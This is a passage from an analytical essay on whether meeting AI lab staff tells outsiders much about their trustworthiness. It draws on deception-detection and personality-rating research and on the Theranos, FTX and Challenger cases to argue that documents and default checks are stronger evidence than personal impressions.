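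The objection is sound, but judges who fail to beat the rule "trust everyone" can still have some ability to tell cooperators from defectors. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, avoided this problem by comparing the odds that a judge would predict cooperation from someone who cooperated with the odds for someone who defected. Combining their three new studies with the 1993 experiment and two replications by other researchers, they found that the odds were 2.2 times as high for cooperators (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6).

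The results differed considerably between studies. The first new study, of 60 students, found no ability to predict players' decisions (a ratio of 0.9), while another, in which those decisions became known, found a ratio of 4.0. The analysis left out players who openly said they would defect, because everyone predicted their decisions correctly.

An odds ratio of 2.2 reflects only modest accuracy. If judges predict cooperation for 80% of cooperators, they must also predict it for about 65% of defectors. A prediction of cooperation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.65, or about 1.2, and a prediction of defection has a likelihood ratio of 0.35 / 0.20, or about 1.8. Sparks and colleagues found that judges predicted cooperation too often, and as with lie detection, their predictions of defection were more informative than their predictions of cooperation.

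The ability to predict who will cooperate in a game may also depend on talking about the game beforehand. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes without telling them that a game would follow. Each then decided whether to keep $3 or give it to another member of the group, who would receive double. They chose to give 66% of the time, but their predictions about one another were no better than chance. People who watched a video of the conversation without knowing about the game did slightly better, though they were significantly better than chance only when judging people of the opposite sex. A lab tour is usually more like this small talk than like a half-hour discussion of one choice.

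Frank's theory also has an evolutionary difficulty, because people who evolved to read one another's intentions may also have evolved to disguise their own. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* points out that the two abilities need not end up evenly matched, and that the high rewards of successful cheating could favour the manipulators.

### A television game for larger stakes

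Belot and colleagues used recordings of a Dutch game show to study how people behave when tempted by more than a few dollars. In each of 69 episodes, two finalists privately chose to share or grab a prize with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. Before choosing, they made short speeches to each other.

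The researchers showed edited episodes to 169 people, mostly students, and paid them for accurate estimates of the probability that each finalist would share. On average, the estimates were 7 percentage points higher for finalists who shared than for those who grabbed. When the researchers treated any estimate over 50% as a prediction that the finalist would share, only 52% of the predictions were right. The viewers had some ability to judge who would share, but too little to be of much use in a yes-or-no decision about one person.

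Watching particular people also made the viewers more trusting than the facts justified. They correctly estimated that 43% of finalists on the show as a whole would share, but their estimates for the finalists they watched averaged 52%. The researchers paid for the two kinds of estimate by different rules, but thought this unlikely to explain the gap. If the same thing happens at AI labs, meeting the staff will make visitors more trusting even when the staff are no more trustworthy than the visitors expected.

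The finalists' unprompted promises were more informative than the viewers realised. Of the finalists who promised to share without being asked, 73% shared, compared with 26% of those who promised only because the host asked them and 28% of those who made no promise. An unprompted promise raised the odds of sharing from 43/57 to 73/27, a likelihood ratio of about 3.6, but viewers raised their estimates by only about 5 percentage points after hearing one. They were better at telling true from false promises when the host had asked the question by surprise, but that result depends on a handful of finalists who kept such promises.

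Finalists who had earned less of the prize themselves were considerably more likely to share it, but this had almost no effect on the viewers' estimates.

The result for unprompted promises is encouraging for people who listen closely to lab staff, but it may not apply well to what staff say. The finalists promised one clearly defined act, in public, minutes before they had to perform it. If a researcher says over dinner that they would resign rather than help release a dangerous model, years may pass before anyone can test that promise, and the researcher may never agree that a particular model is dangerous enough to resign over.

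### Ratings by people who know someone well

Friends, relatives and colleagues have far more information about a person than interviewers or television viewers do. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined studies in which such people rated someone's personality, covering 44,178 people in 263 samples. One of its tests compared a single acquaintance's ratings with the person's self-ratings. The table lists the correlations for three traits that matter in judging lab staff, corrected for day-to-day fluctuations in ratings.

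| Who gave the rating | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | .57 | .54 | .50 |
| Friends | .51 | .42 | .39 |
| Work colleagues | .24 | .18 | .31 |
| Casual acquaintances | .32 | .21 | .23 |
| Strangers | .18 | .10 | .12 |

The low figures for colleagues are surprising, since colleagues may see each other every day. Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy improves judgment much more than frequent contact does. They describe a study of students assigned to share a room with a stranger. After two weeks, the roommates' ratings of each other were mostly about as accurate as those of colleagues. After 15 weeks, they were as accurate as those of friends or family, whether or not the roommates got on well. Colleagues mostly don't see how someone behaves in private, as roommates do.

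Agreement with self-ratings is an imperfect test, because a friend may have accepted someone's flattering view of themselves. Predicting behaviour is a harder test, and people who know someone do well at it. One other person's rating of a student's conscientiousness had a validity of .41 for academic achievement, compared with .25 or less for the student's own rating. By the same conversion as for interviews, this gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Connelly and Ones estimated that the validity would rise to .69 if researchers could average out the quirks of individual raters, which would give a ratio of about 2.9.

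Individual raters' quirks affect their judgments considerably. For a trait on which two raters typically correlate at .30, researchers need about ten raters to get an average with a reliability above .80. One friend's praise of a lab's chief executive is therefore much weaker evidence than similar, independent judgments from ten people. Agreeableness is especially hard to judge, and even people who know someone well rate it inconsistently. Connelly and Ones suspect that these ratings depend partly on how much the rater likes the person. A friend's report that an engineer is careful may thus be better evidence than a report that the engineer is kind.

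Knowledge of someone's character also seems to carry over from one part of life to another. In a study of 97 people and 291 raters, *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* found that ratings from acquaintances who knew a person only outside work predicted job performance better than the person's own ratings did. This supports outsiders who trust a friend at a lab without having seen the friend at work. But friends can still be biased, and some of Sam Bankman-Fried's friends misjudged him badly.

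### From ordinary conduct to conduct under pressure

A long working relationship lets an observer compare what people say with what they later do. Over several years, a colleague may see someone miss a deadline, take the blame for a mistake or argue with a superior, often when that person is not trying to impress anyone. The colleague can also notice that a first impression was wrong. A visitor at a dinner or on a tour usually sees a few hours of planned conversation and never learns how any predictions turned out. But the low figures for colleagues in the table suggest that years in the same building are not enough. A colleague who has worked closely with someone through a serious disagreement is a better judge of that person than one who has only attended the same meetings.

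Evidence that predicts grades and job performance well may be little help in predicting how someone will act when safety requires sacrifice. Earlier grades predict later ones so well because a student's next semester is much like the previous one. A decision to stop training a valuable model may come only once in a career, and nobody at the lab may have faced anything like it before. The people who know the staff best will mostly have watched them in ordinary conditions, when being cautious meant giving up little.

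Job performance is also an imperfect stand-in for safe conduct because it measures how much someone contributes to the organisation's goals, usually as judged by a supervisor. At a company under commercial pressure, an engineer who finishes a model on time may be rated higher than one who delays it by insisting on another test. Even a method that predicted performance perfectly could then favour the less cautious engineer.

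The games come closer to the moral choice, since the players had to give up money to honor someone's trust. But the sums were small compared with the equity that many lab employees hold, and each player decided alone and immediately. An employee who objects to a release may have to persist for months against people they like and admire, with their job at risk. The most relevant witness is someone who has seen the employee do that before, but few visitors will meet such a person.

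## Theranos and FTX: what investors and friends missed

Investors have more reason than students in an experiment to judge people carefully, because they lose money if they are wrong. They can also meet a founder repeatedly and ask for documents. Even so, experienced investors trusted Elizabeth Holmes and Sam Bankman-Fried. Holmes founded Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, in 2003, and a jury convicted her in January 2022 of defrauding its investors. Bankman-Fried started FTX in 2019, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Lawsuits, trials and reporters have revealed much of what was in the companies' records, so we can compare people's impressions of the founders with what they could have learned from the records.

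### What Theranos showed its visitors

Theranos said its desktop machine could run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In March 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Holmes and the company, alleging that they had raised more than $700 million by deceiving investors (SEC, 2018). Theranos offered over 200 tests but ran at most 12 of them on its own device. It ran another 50 or 60 on other manufacturers' machines that it had modified to take small samples, and did the rest with standard equipment or sent them to outside laboratories. It never tested patients' blood on the miniLab, the newer machine it showed to visitors.

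Theranos and Holmes settled the SEC's fraud case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). Witnesses at Holmes's criminal trial later supported parts of the complaint under oath.

Prospective investors usually met Holmes at the company's headquarters, where she talked about her fear of needles and her hope of catching diseases earlier. Often a technician then gave a demonstration, pricking an investor's finger and either putting the sample into a Theranos machine or taking it away. According to the SEC, Theranos often tested these samples on other companies' machines without telling the investor. In those cases a correct result was no evidence of whether the Theranos machine worked, because the investor would have received it either way.

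O'Brien's *What we learned this week in the trial of Elizabeth Holmes* describes the evidence about a 2014 investment in Theranos by the family of Betsy DeVos, a former US education secretary. Jerry Tubergen, who ran the family's investment company, met Holmes at a conference and told the family it was "one of the most interesting meetings I can recall". That October, Tubergen, a colleague named Lisa Peterson and three members of the family visited Theranos, where one of them gave blood from a finger. The family then invested $100 million, twice what it had planned.

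Charm may not fully explain the extra $50 million, because the visitors also heard false facts. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported Peterson's testimony that they were "told that there was $140M in revenue" at this meeting. Theranos recorded little more than $100,000 in revenue that year, according to the SEC. Nobody can separate the effect of Holmes's manner from the effect of the revenue figure. But the visitors accepted the figure because they trusted the person who gave it to them, and they doubled their investment without seeing accounts that would have contradicted it.

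Holmes also chose which investors to approach. Peterson testified that she went to very rich families to avoid larger investment firms, which might have pressed her to list the company on the stock market, according to Bloomberg's *How Elizabeth Holmes Lured Rich Families to Back Theranos*. Whatever her motive, this made prospective investors less likely to have specialists on staff. At least one professional investor, the hedge fund PFM, also put money in. It later alleged in a lawsuit that Theranos had claimed to have tests covering 99.9% of all laboratory requests, as Fortune (2016) reported.

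### Who vouched for Holmes

The best-known directors of Theranos were former statesmen and military officers, including George Shultz, Henry Kissinger and James Mattis. They had experience in judging people and negotiating, but not in assessing whether a blood test was accurate. An investor impressed by the board was relying on these men's impressions of Holmes.

Theranos also sent investors a binder that included admiring articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, *Wired* and *Fortune*. The *Fortune* article stated that the company did not buy analysers from other companies. All three articles followed interviews with Holmes, so investors who read them were mostly reading her claims in journalists' words. The DeVos family's adviser also took comfort from other investors, noting in an email that the Walmart heirs were taking part.

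Such endorsements seem to add up, but they do so only if the people giving them have looked into the matter separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that one investor's approval after a real investigation has a likelihood ratio of 3. Three investors who each investigated would give

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

in the company's favour. If the second and third invested only because the first had, the ratio for all three would still be 3. The same discount applies when several people praise an AI lab after talking to the same two friends who work there.

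### Documents that investors could have checked

The binder contained reports that seemed to come from large drug companies. Peterson testified that she had relied on one with Pfizer's logo, which appeared to confirm that the technology worked, but Theranos had written it. Holmes's lawyer pointed out that Theranos's address and website were at the bottom of every page. Peterson replied that she had not recognised the address.

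Constance Cullen, a scientist at the drug company Schering-Plough, studied Theranos's methods in 2009 and reached no conclusion, partly because Holmes was "cagey" in answering her questions. Theranos then wrote its own favourable report, and Holmes later sent Walgreens a version with Schering-Plough's logo and an even more favourable conclusion. Cullen's personal impression of Holmes was accurate and useful because she was a specialist who asked technical questions and noticed the lack of answers. An investor could have telephoned her to ask what she had found.

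Holmes's lawyer also asked why Peterson had not hired medical experts or visited a Walgreens pharmacy that offered the tests. Experts might have helped, but a visit could have misled her. According to the SEC, when prospective investors tried the service in a shop, Holmes had staff remove from the order any tests that Theranos could not do with finger-prick blood.

The table lists facts that existed before most of the investors paid, and how each should have affected a careful reader.

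| Fact about Theranos | How an investor could have learned it | What it should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos wrote the "Pfizer" report | The address on each page, or a call to Pfizer | Almost everything, since an honest company has little reason to put another firm's logo on its own report |
| Revenue was tiny | Audited accounts, or the figures Theranos gave the firm that valued its shares | Almost everything, since investors had heard figures hundreds of times higher |
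| US drug regulators said that the machine needed their approval | Their letters to Theranos | A good deal, since Holmes told investors that seeking approval was voluntary |
| Theranos tested samples in central laboratories, not in the shops | The company's website | Something, though an honest company might also start this way |
| Holmes held over 99% of the votes | The shareholders' resolution of early 2014 | Little about fraud, but a lot about whether anyone could stop her |

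None of these facts depends on judging Holmes's character. The first two are also very strong evidence because they contradict specific claims, whereas a warm or evasive manner can have many causes.

### Walgreens, Safeway and the staff of Theranos

Some companies investigated Theranos and still missed its problems. According to Fortune (2021), Steve Burd, the former head of the supermarket chain Safeway, testified that his company spent at least 100 hours investigating Theranos before signing an agreement in 2010. Safeway then put more than $350 million into the project and refitted nearly 1,000 shops for blood tests that never took place there. Holmes's lawyers said both Safeway and Walgreens had consulted experts at leading medical institutions.

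Theranos, however, controlled most of what its partners saw. In the summer of 2013, according to the SEC's complaint, Walgreens executives ("Pharmacy A" in the complaint) gave blood in a room full of Theranos machines, but Theranos secretly ran some of the tests on modified machines from other manufacturers. Holmes also led the executives through a laboratory where she had told staff to set out rows of miniLabs that could not be used on patients. At the end of that year, Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million fee early.

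Walgreens had also hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, who asked for better evidence in 2010. According to John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who later exposed Theranos, Hunter asked to see the company's laboratory and to compare its results with those of Stanford's hospital, and Theranos agreed to neither. Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because its executives feared losing the deal to a rival.

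Theranos's refusal to compare test results was more informative than its refusal to show its laboratory. An honest company with valuable secrets may keep a competitor's former employee out of its laboratory. But comparing results for the same patients reveals nothing about how a machine works, so an honest company whose machine works has much less reason to refuse. When an AI lab declines an outsider's request, the outsider can likewise ask whether the lab could have granted it without revealing anything valuable.

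Most Theranos employees could not have warned a visitor. According to a parallel complaint by the SEC (2018), Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, had laboratory staff use code names for other manufacturers' machines in the computer system so that even colleagues would not know about them. An engineer or a salesperson could therefore have sincerely told visitors that Theranos tested blood on its own devices, and even a visitor who could detect every lie would not have learned the truth from them.

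The people who exposed the company had worked with the devices. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two young employees, had seen them fail quality checks. Shultz took his doubts to his grandfather George, who sat on the board and believed Holmes. Both employees later talked to Carreyrou, whose first article, in October 2015, reported that Theranos did only a small share of its tests on its own device. George Shultz's mistake is a particularly clear example of trusting an impression over the record, because his own grandson could describe specific failed tests.

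### Investors' meetings with Bankman-Fried

Before FTX, Bankman-Fried ran Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that he and Tara Mac Aulay started in 2017. Both belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they planned to give away much of their profit. FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade. It collapsed in November 2022 because billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to Alameda.

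The investor Alexander Pack met Bankman-Fried and his executives more than a dozen times in 2018 and 2019 while considering an investment in Alameda. *In 2020 Sam Bankman-Fried tweeted about a VC ‘horror story.’* (Beltran, 2022) gives Pack's side of it. Pack was "very taken with him" and thought Bankman-Fried one of the cleverest people he had ever met. But Alameda had no auditor, only confusing spreadsheets, one with a note acknowledging poor record-keeping in the first months. Profits were falling, and Pack had to ask questions for months before the executives told him about trading errors that had cost around $15 million. Bankman-Fried also kept changing what the investment would cover, and wanted more money to include the new exchange.

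Pack also asked what Alameda's existing lenders would think about the new investment. Bankman-Fried answered that he probably wouldn't tell them and that "We'll figure out some way to keep it secret." Pack realised that Bankman-Fried could just as easily keep secrets from him. The conversation was useful evidence because Bankman-Fried said what he would do to people who had trusted him. A listener could have drawn the same conclusion whether they found him charming or disliked him.

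Pack gave this account after the collapse, when it reflected well on him. Bankman-Fried told Beltran that Alameda had rejected a low offer from Pack's firm, and that the firm asked months later to buy FTX's digital tokens at a much higher valuation. If that is true, the firm was less alarmed at the time than Pack remembered. The spreadsheets, which *Fortune* examined, are better evidence than either man's recollection, and they support what Pack said about the state of the accounts.

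Jeff John Roberts, an editor at *Fortune*, based his opinion of Bankman-Fried on a single meeting, an interview of over an hour in July 2022 for a cover story, four months before FTX collapsed. In *How SBF fooled everyone*, Roberts (2022) admitted that he was charmed by an untidy man in a T-shirt who played with a fidget spinner and talked about the importance of trust in business. He wished he had demanded documents instead of assuming that investors such as Sequoia Capital would never back a worthless company.

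Sequoia's investment was weaker evidence than Roberts assumed. A venture capital firm expects many of its investments to fail and relies on a few to pay for the rest, so it can do well while checking each company only lightly. Another month of checks may lose it a good deal to a competitor. Sequoia had mainly needed to know whether FTX might become enormously valuable. Customers needed to know whether their money was safe, because they could lose most of the savings they kept on the exchange and had no such portfolio to make up for the loss.

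Some investors checked for longer. Temasek, the Singaporean state investment firm, spent eight months examining FTX and reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit. It invested $275 million and lost all of it. Pack thought Bankman-Fried had learned from their negotiations how to hide the warning signs. Any check on people who want to pass it has this problem, because someone who fails one investor's questions can prepare for the next investor's.

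### What friends and former colleagues knew

In April 2018, four of Alameda's executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes a document they prepared for the meeting, in which they accused him of "misreporting numbers" and of not telling investors about poor results, and wrote that the team did not trust him to meet investors alone. A former engineer told the magazine that Alameda had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. When Bankman-Fried refused, all four left, along with roughly half of the 30 employees.

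According to TIME, Mac Aulay and others warned several leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. At least three people spoke to William MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped found the movement and had known him since 2013. One senior figure wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". Others treated the conflict as a typical quarrel at a young company, or as one person's word against another's. MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions during an outside investigation.

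In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!" In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill explained that he had only wanted the two men to talk, since Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a good investment. But Musk had asked about Bankman-Fried himself, and MacAskill's answer reflected their nine-year friendship but left out the accusations he had heard during that time.

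Habryka quoted an essay by Nate Soares on well-meaning people who do harm. Soares had both kinds of evidence too. He had argued with Bankman-Fried about decision theory at a party and enjoyed a late-night conversation at his house. But several of Soares's friends had worked at Alameda and left feeling badly treated. By late 2020 their stories had convinced him that Bankman-Fried was ruthless and would break informal agreements. When one of these friends asked whether it would be good for Bankman-Fried to succeed, Soares still guessed that it would. Days before the collapse, a trader asked him whether Bankman-Fried had taken customers' money, and Soares said he would be quite surprised if so.

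Soares later decided that he had treated the two kinds of evidence as conflicting when they were about different things. His own meetings suggested that Bankman-Fried had good aims, and his friends' experience showed how Bankman-Fried treated people while pursuing those aims. Both could be true, and together they described someone who might do great harm with good intentions. An observer who hears that an AI lab's leaders are idealistic and that they broke a promise could make the same mistake by averaging the two reports into a vaguely favourable opinion.

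In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, Ben West, who worked at Alameda for about three months and resigned in 2018, gives a milder account of the company than TIME's sources did. He thought Bankman-Fried was a bad manager who never prepared for their meetings. But Bankman-Fried let him advise applicants against joining, and paid him for a promised share of the company even though they had signed nothing. West believes he could have predicted that FTX would keep poor accounts, but not how poor they were.

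People also disagree about what the early complaints implied. In the comments on MacAskill's reflections, one person argued that lying to investors is practically proof of fraud, and that Alameda's single pool of money was a further sign of it. Another replied that a firm trading on its own account doesn't need to separate its money, so the pool at that stage pointed to incompetence. The reply is reasonable about the pool, but it doesn't address the accusation of misreporting numbers to investors.

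None of the former employees foresaw theft on this scale, and some readers conclude that the warnings were useless. A calculation with invented figures suggests otherwise. Suppose that one ambitious young financial company in 50 is committing or will commit a serious fraud. Suppose also that in 20% of those companies, but only 1% of the others, most of the senior managers resign and accuse the founder of lying. The likelihood ratio is 20, and the odds of fraud become

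1/49 × 20 = 20/49

which is a probability of about 29%. Someone who heard the warnings could take them seriously and still expect no fraud. But nobody should vouch for a person with a 29% chance of being a fraudster, and the figure is high enough to justify a demand to see the accounts.

John Ray, who had managed what was left of the energy company Enron after its accounting scandal, took over FTX when it went bankrupt. He wrote in a court filing that he had never "seen such a complete failure of corporate controls", as quoted in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. Ray reported that the FTX group had no accurate list of its bank accounts and that supervisors approved payments by posting emojis in a chat. Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting.

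An outsider could have discovered some of this by asking for something routine, such as the minutes of the last four board meetings. The table compares what different people could have known before the collapse.

| Fact about Alameda or FTX | Who could have known it | What it should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried owned both the exchange and a large firm that traded on it | Anyone | A reason to ask what kept customers' money away from Alameda |
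| FTX had no effective board | Anyone who asked for minutes | Little about fraud, since many young companies lack one, but a lot about whether anyone could overrule him |
| FTX's papers for investors did not clearly explain its tokens and debts | Investors who received them | Enough to withhold money until FTX explained them |
| Alameda's managers had accused him of misreporting numbers and left | Former staff, and those they warned | A great deal about his honesty |
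| Customers' money had gone to Alameda | A few insiders, or an auditor with access to the accounts of both companies | Everything |

Most people who knew the fourth fact were not deciding whether to invest. Investors could have reached them by calling former employees. This also collects evidence from people, but in a very different way from spending an hour with the founder.

### Why the auditors and inspectors missed it

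Defenders of personal judgment can fairly object that both companies also passed formal checks. FTX had auditors, and Theranos's laboratories had the federal certificate that US laboratories need to test patients' samples. If visitors' good impressions count for little because fraudulent companies also earned them, clean audits and certificates should count for little too.

One firm audited FTX's American exchange and another, Prager Metis, audited the international one, but neither audit covered Alameda. A commenter on West's post cited reports that the auditors had not examined FTX's internal controls, the procedures that determine who can move money and who would notice, because the law does not require this of private companies. Temasek therefore had audited evidence that FTX was profitable, but that evidence could not rule out that FTX had lent its customers' deposits to its owner.

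The audits that did take place were also poor. In September 2024 the SEC charged Prager Metis with negligence, alleging that it had not understood the risk created by FTX's relationship with Alameda, and the firm settled. Commenters on West's post wondered why such a rich company had not hired one of the four largest accounting firms. One suggested an innocent reason: thorough audits are expensive and disruptive, so a company buys only as much reassurance as its customers demand. If so, choosing a lesser auditor is only weak evidence of fraud, but it is still a reason to give the audit less weight. Another reason is that auditors depend on the companies they audit for their fees.

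Theranos's certificate had a similar gap. Certification covers how a laboratory is run, including its staff, procedures and quality control. Another agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews testing devices, but it had traditionally not reviewed tests that a laboratory develops for its own use. Holmes argued that this applied to Theranos's tests. FDA officials told her in late 2013 and 2014 that they disagreed, according to the SEC, but Theranos kept testing patients. An investor could therefore see a valid certificate even though no regulator had confirmed that the company's machine gave accurate results.

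The inspections had the same weakness as the investors' tours. Carreyrou reported that when a state inspector came in December 2013, the company showed the laboratory with commercial machines and kept staff from going in and out of the room that held its own devices. In 2015 Cheung wrote to federal regulators about what she had seen there. The regulator's powers had not changed since 2013, but the inspectors who came after her letter knew what to look for because they had information from someone who had used the machines. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services found that Theranos had put some patients in "immediate jeopardy", according to SSEK Law Firm, which represents investors.

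Even after these failures, formal checks remain stronger evidence than impressions because their gaps are easier to find. Someone reading an auditor's report can see that it does not cover Alameda and ask for one that does. It is much harder to tell what an hour's conversation failed to reveal about a founder's character. West concluded that checks should happen by default, whether or not anyone is suspicious, rather than depend on people noticing warning signs and then arguing about whether they are serious enough. Default checks would also spare friends from seeming to accuse someone they like.

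### Judging from famous failures

Theranos and FTX are famous because they ended in disaster, which makes them a biased sample. Many founders who charm investors run honest companies, and journalists have no reason to write about the visitors who rightly trusted them. Pack's story reached the public because his doubts proved correct. Journalists don't write about investors who walked away from a founder with messy spreadsheets and missed a fortune.

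Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 founders are frauds, and that 80% of the frauds and 60% of the honest founders make a wonderful impression. That gives 16 charming frauds and 588 charming honest founders. A reader who studies only the frauds learns that four in five were charming, which sounds alarming. But the chance that a charming founder is a fraud is

16 / (16 + 588) ≈ 2.6%

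compared with 2% for founders in general. Famous cases can provide the 80% but not the 60%, which a likelihood ratio also needs. The two cases prove that an excellent impression is compatible with fraud. They cannot establish that charm is a bad sign, or that impressions of founders are worthless on average.

Hindsight distorts the warning signs in the same way. Roberts's list of things he should have noticed includes the lack of a board, jokey numbers in FTX's funding announcements and a chief executive who played computer games when he should have been working. Many honest technology companies would fit part of that description. In early 2022, about 40 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave FTX a 1% chance of defaulting on its customers' funds within the year. They had seen most of the public signs and weren't friends with Bankman-Fried, so affection alone cannot explain why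 people missed the fraud.

The forged report and the missing board minutes are less vulnerable to this objection. Even without knowing how the story ended, one can judge that an honest company would hardly ever put another firm's logo on its own report. Asking how often an honest company would do the same thing is a useful test for any warning sign taken from a scandal, including those that critics now apply to AI labs.

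Both cases are also limited as comparisons because they involve fraud, whereas people who worry about AI labs mostly fear sincere mistakes. Fraud leaves records that contradict what the fraudster tells outsiders. Theranos, for example, gave investors one set of revenue figures and sent the true ones to the firm that valued its shares. If a lab's leaders sincerely overestimate their model's safety, the lab's internal documents will probably contain the same overestimate, and an investigator who compares them with the leaders' public statements will find no contradiction.

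Holmes herself may have been partly sincere. She had sold none of her shares when the SEC sued, which is hard to explain if she thought the company was worthless. Announcing the charges, Jina Choi, director of the SEC's San Francisco office, said that founders owe investors the truth about the present state of their technology as well as their hopes for it. Holmes's belief in the machine she hoped to build may have made it easier to lie about the one she had. What critics fear from AI labs is closer to this than to simple theft, though nothing in the complaint shows how much she believed.

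In 2010, Hunter proposed comparing Theranos's results with a hospital's on the same patients' blood, which would have exposed faulty results whether Holmes was lying or mistaken. An outsider assessing a frontier lab has no equivalent check. Researchers can test a new model for dangerous behaviour, but they have no trusted second measurement to show whether their tests would catch it.

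## How organisations of sincere people become unsafe

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The launch involved no fraud, and the people who approved it dreaded an accident. The disaster is therefore a good test of the second claim in the argument from impressions, that sincere and careful staff make an organisation act safely.

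The Challenger accident began when a rubber seal failed in one of the space shuttle's two boosters. Each booster was made of steel segments stacked end to end, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The primary ring was supposed to hold in the burning gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters for NASA, did not expect hot gas to touch either ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how engineers found that gas was reaching the rings, and why the shuttle kept flying.

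| Date | What engineers found | Why flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have tightened | Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 53 thousandths of an inch into a primary ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 90 thousandths, and a ring had sealed in tests with 95 missing |
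| January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F (12°C), gas had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring at the nozzle had lost 171 thousandths and never sealed, and gas had damaged the secondary ring | NASA and Thiokol blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, and raised the pressure |

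The standard for acceptable erosion loosened as the damage got worse. At first, any erosion violated the design. By 1984, up to 90 thousandths of an inch was considered tolerable, and in 1985 a ring lost nearly twice that. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to the NASA managers that this result should have made them doubt their calculation for the other joints too.

Thiokol also had evidence that cold was dangerous. In early 1985 it squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then drew the plates apart, as happens in a joint when a booster fires. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

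The night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights on which rings had suffered damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, but the managers had left out the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had damaged rings in the joints between segments. All four flights at 63°F or below did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

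(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%

*Challenger* launched at 31°F (−1°C).

Each safe return made the next flight seem safer. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. Suppose one engineer thinks the chance of losing a shuttle is 1 in 1,000 per flight, and another thinks it is 1 in 25. The first would put the chance of 24 safe flights in a row at 0.999²⁴, or about 98%, and the second at 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. NASA's 24 safe flights before the loss of *Challenger* therefore favoured the first engineer's estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6.

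### Why Vaughan found conformity

The Commission blamed managers for not acting on warnings or passing them on, and much of the public concluded that NASA had knowingly risked lives to keep to its schedule. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied corporate misconduct, expected to find more at NASA. She changed her mind after studying the records. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) called the Challenger disaster a mistake that could happen in any organisation.

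The Thiokol engineers who objected to the Challenger launch had themselves assessed the O-rings for years and repeatedly recommended flying. NASA could also have waited until the afternoon, when the temperature was forecast to be between 40 and 50°F. Vaughan thinks managers would have waited if they had believed the morning launch was unsafe.

She describes what she calls the normalisation of deviance. When engineers saw something that violated the design, they analysed it, decided the shuttle could tolerate it and from then on treated it as normal. The warnings were easy to misread at the time. Several flights without damage often followed one with a damaged ring, so repairs seemed to have worked. The cold before the January 1985 launch was so unusual for Florida that nobody expected it again. When erosion began to appear on every flight in mid-1985, engineers had predicted it, so they took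 it as confirmation that they understood the joint.

NASA's rules made this worse. Its engineering tradition required numbers, so a hunch that something was wrong did not count as an argument against flying. NASA had won Congress's support for the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves, so everyone knew without being told that the schedule mattered. Staff also had many procedures to follow, and once they had followed them all, they felt they had done everything possible for safety.

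All of this affected the final discussion, a teleconference between 34 people at three sites. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. But their hurriedly prepared charts included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F, and data on damage at 75°F. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama angrily attacked the analysis. Four Thiokol managers then overruled the engineers in a private discussion. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The Thiokol engineers did not know that people at the other sites had expected a cancellation, or that Marshall's top decision-maker had been listing people to call to stop the launch.

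The Commission's findings make it hard to fully accept Vaughan's claim that NASA managers followed every launch decision rule. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, put a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, and then waived it for every later flight. NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this one. Thiokol also asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system before anyone had solved it. The engineer who drafted the request said he did it "because I was asked to". These were real failures, but they do not look like a plan to deceive, since a manager who wanted to hide the danger would be unlikely to have imposed the constraint himself.

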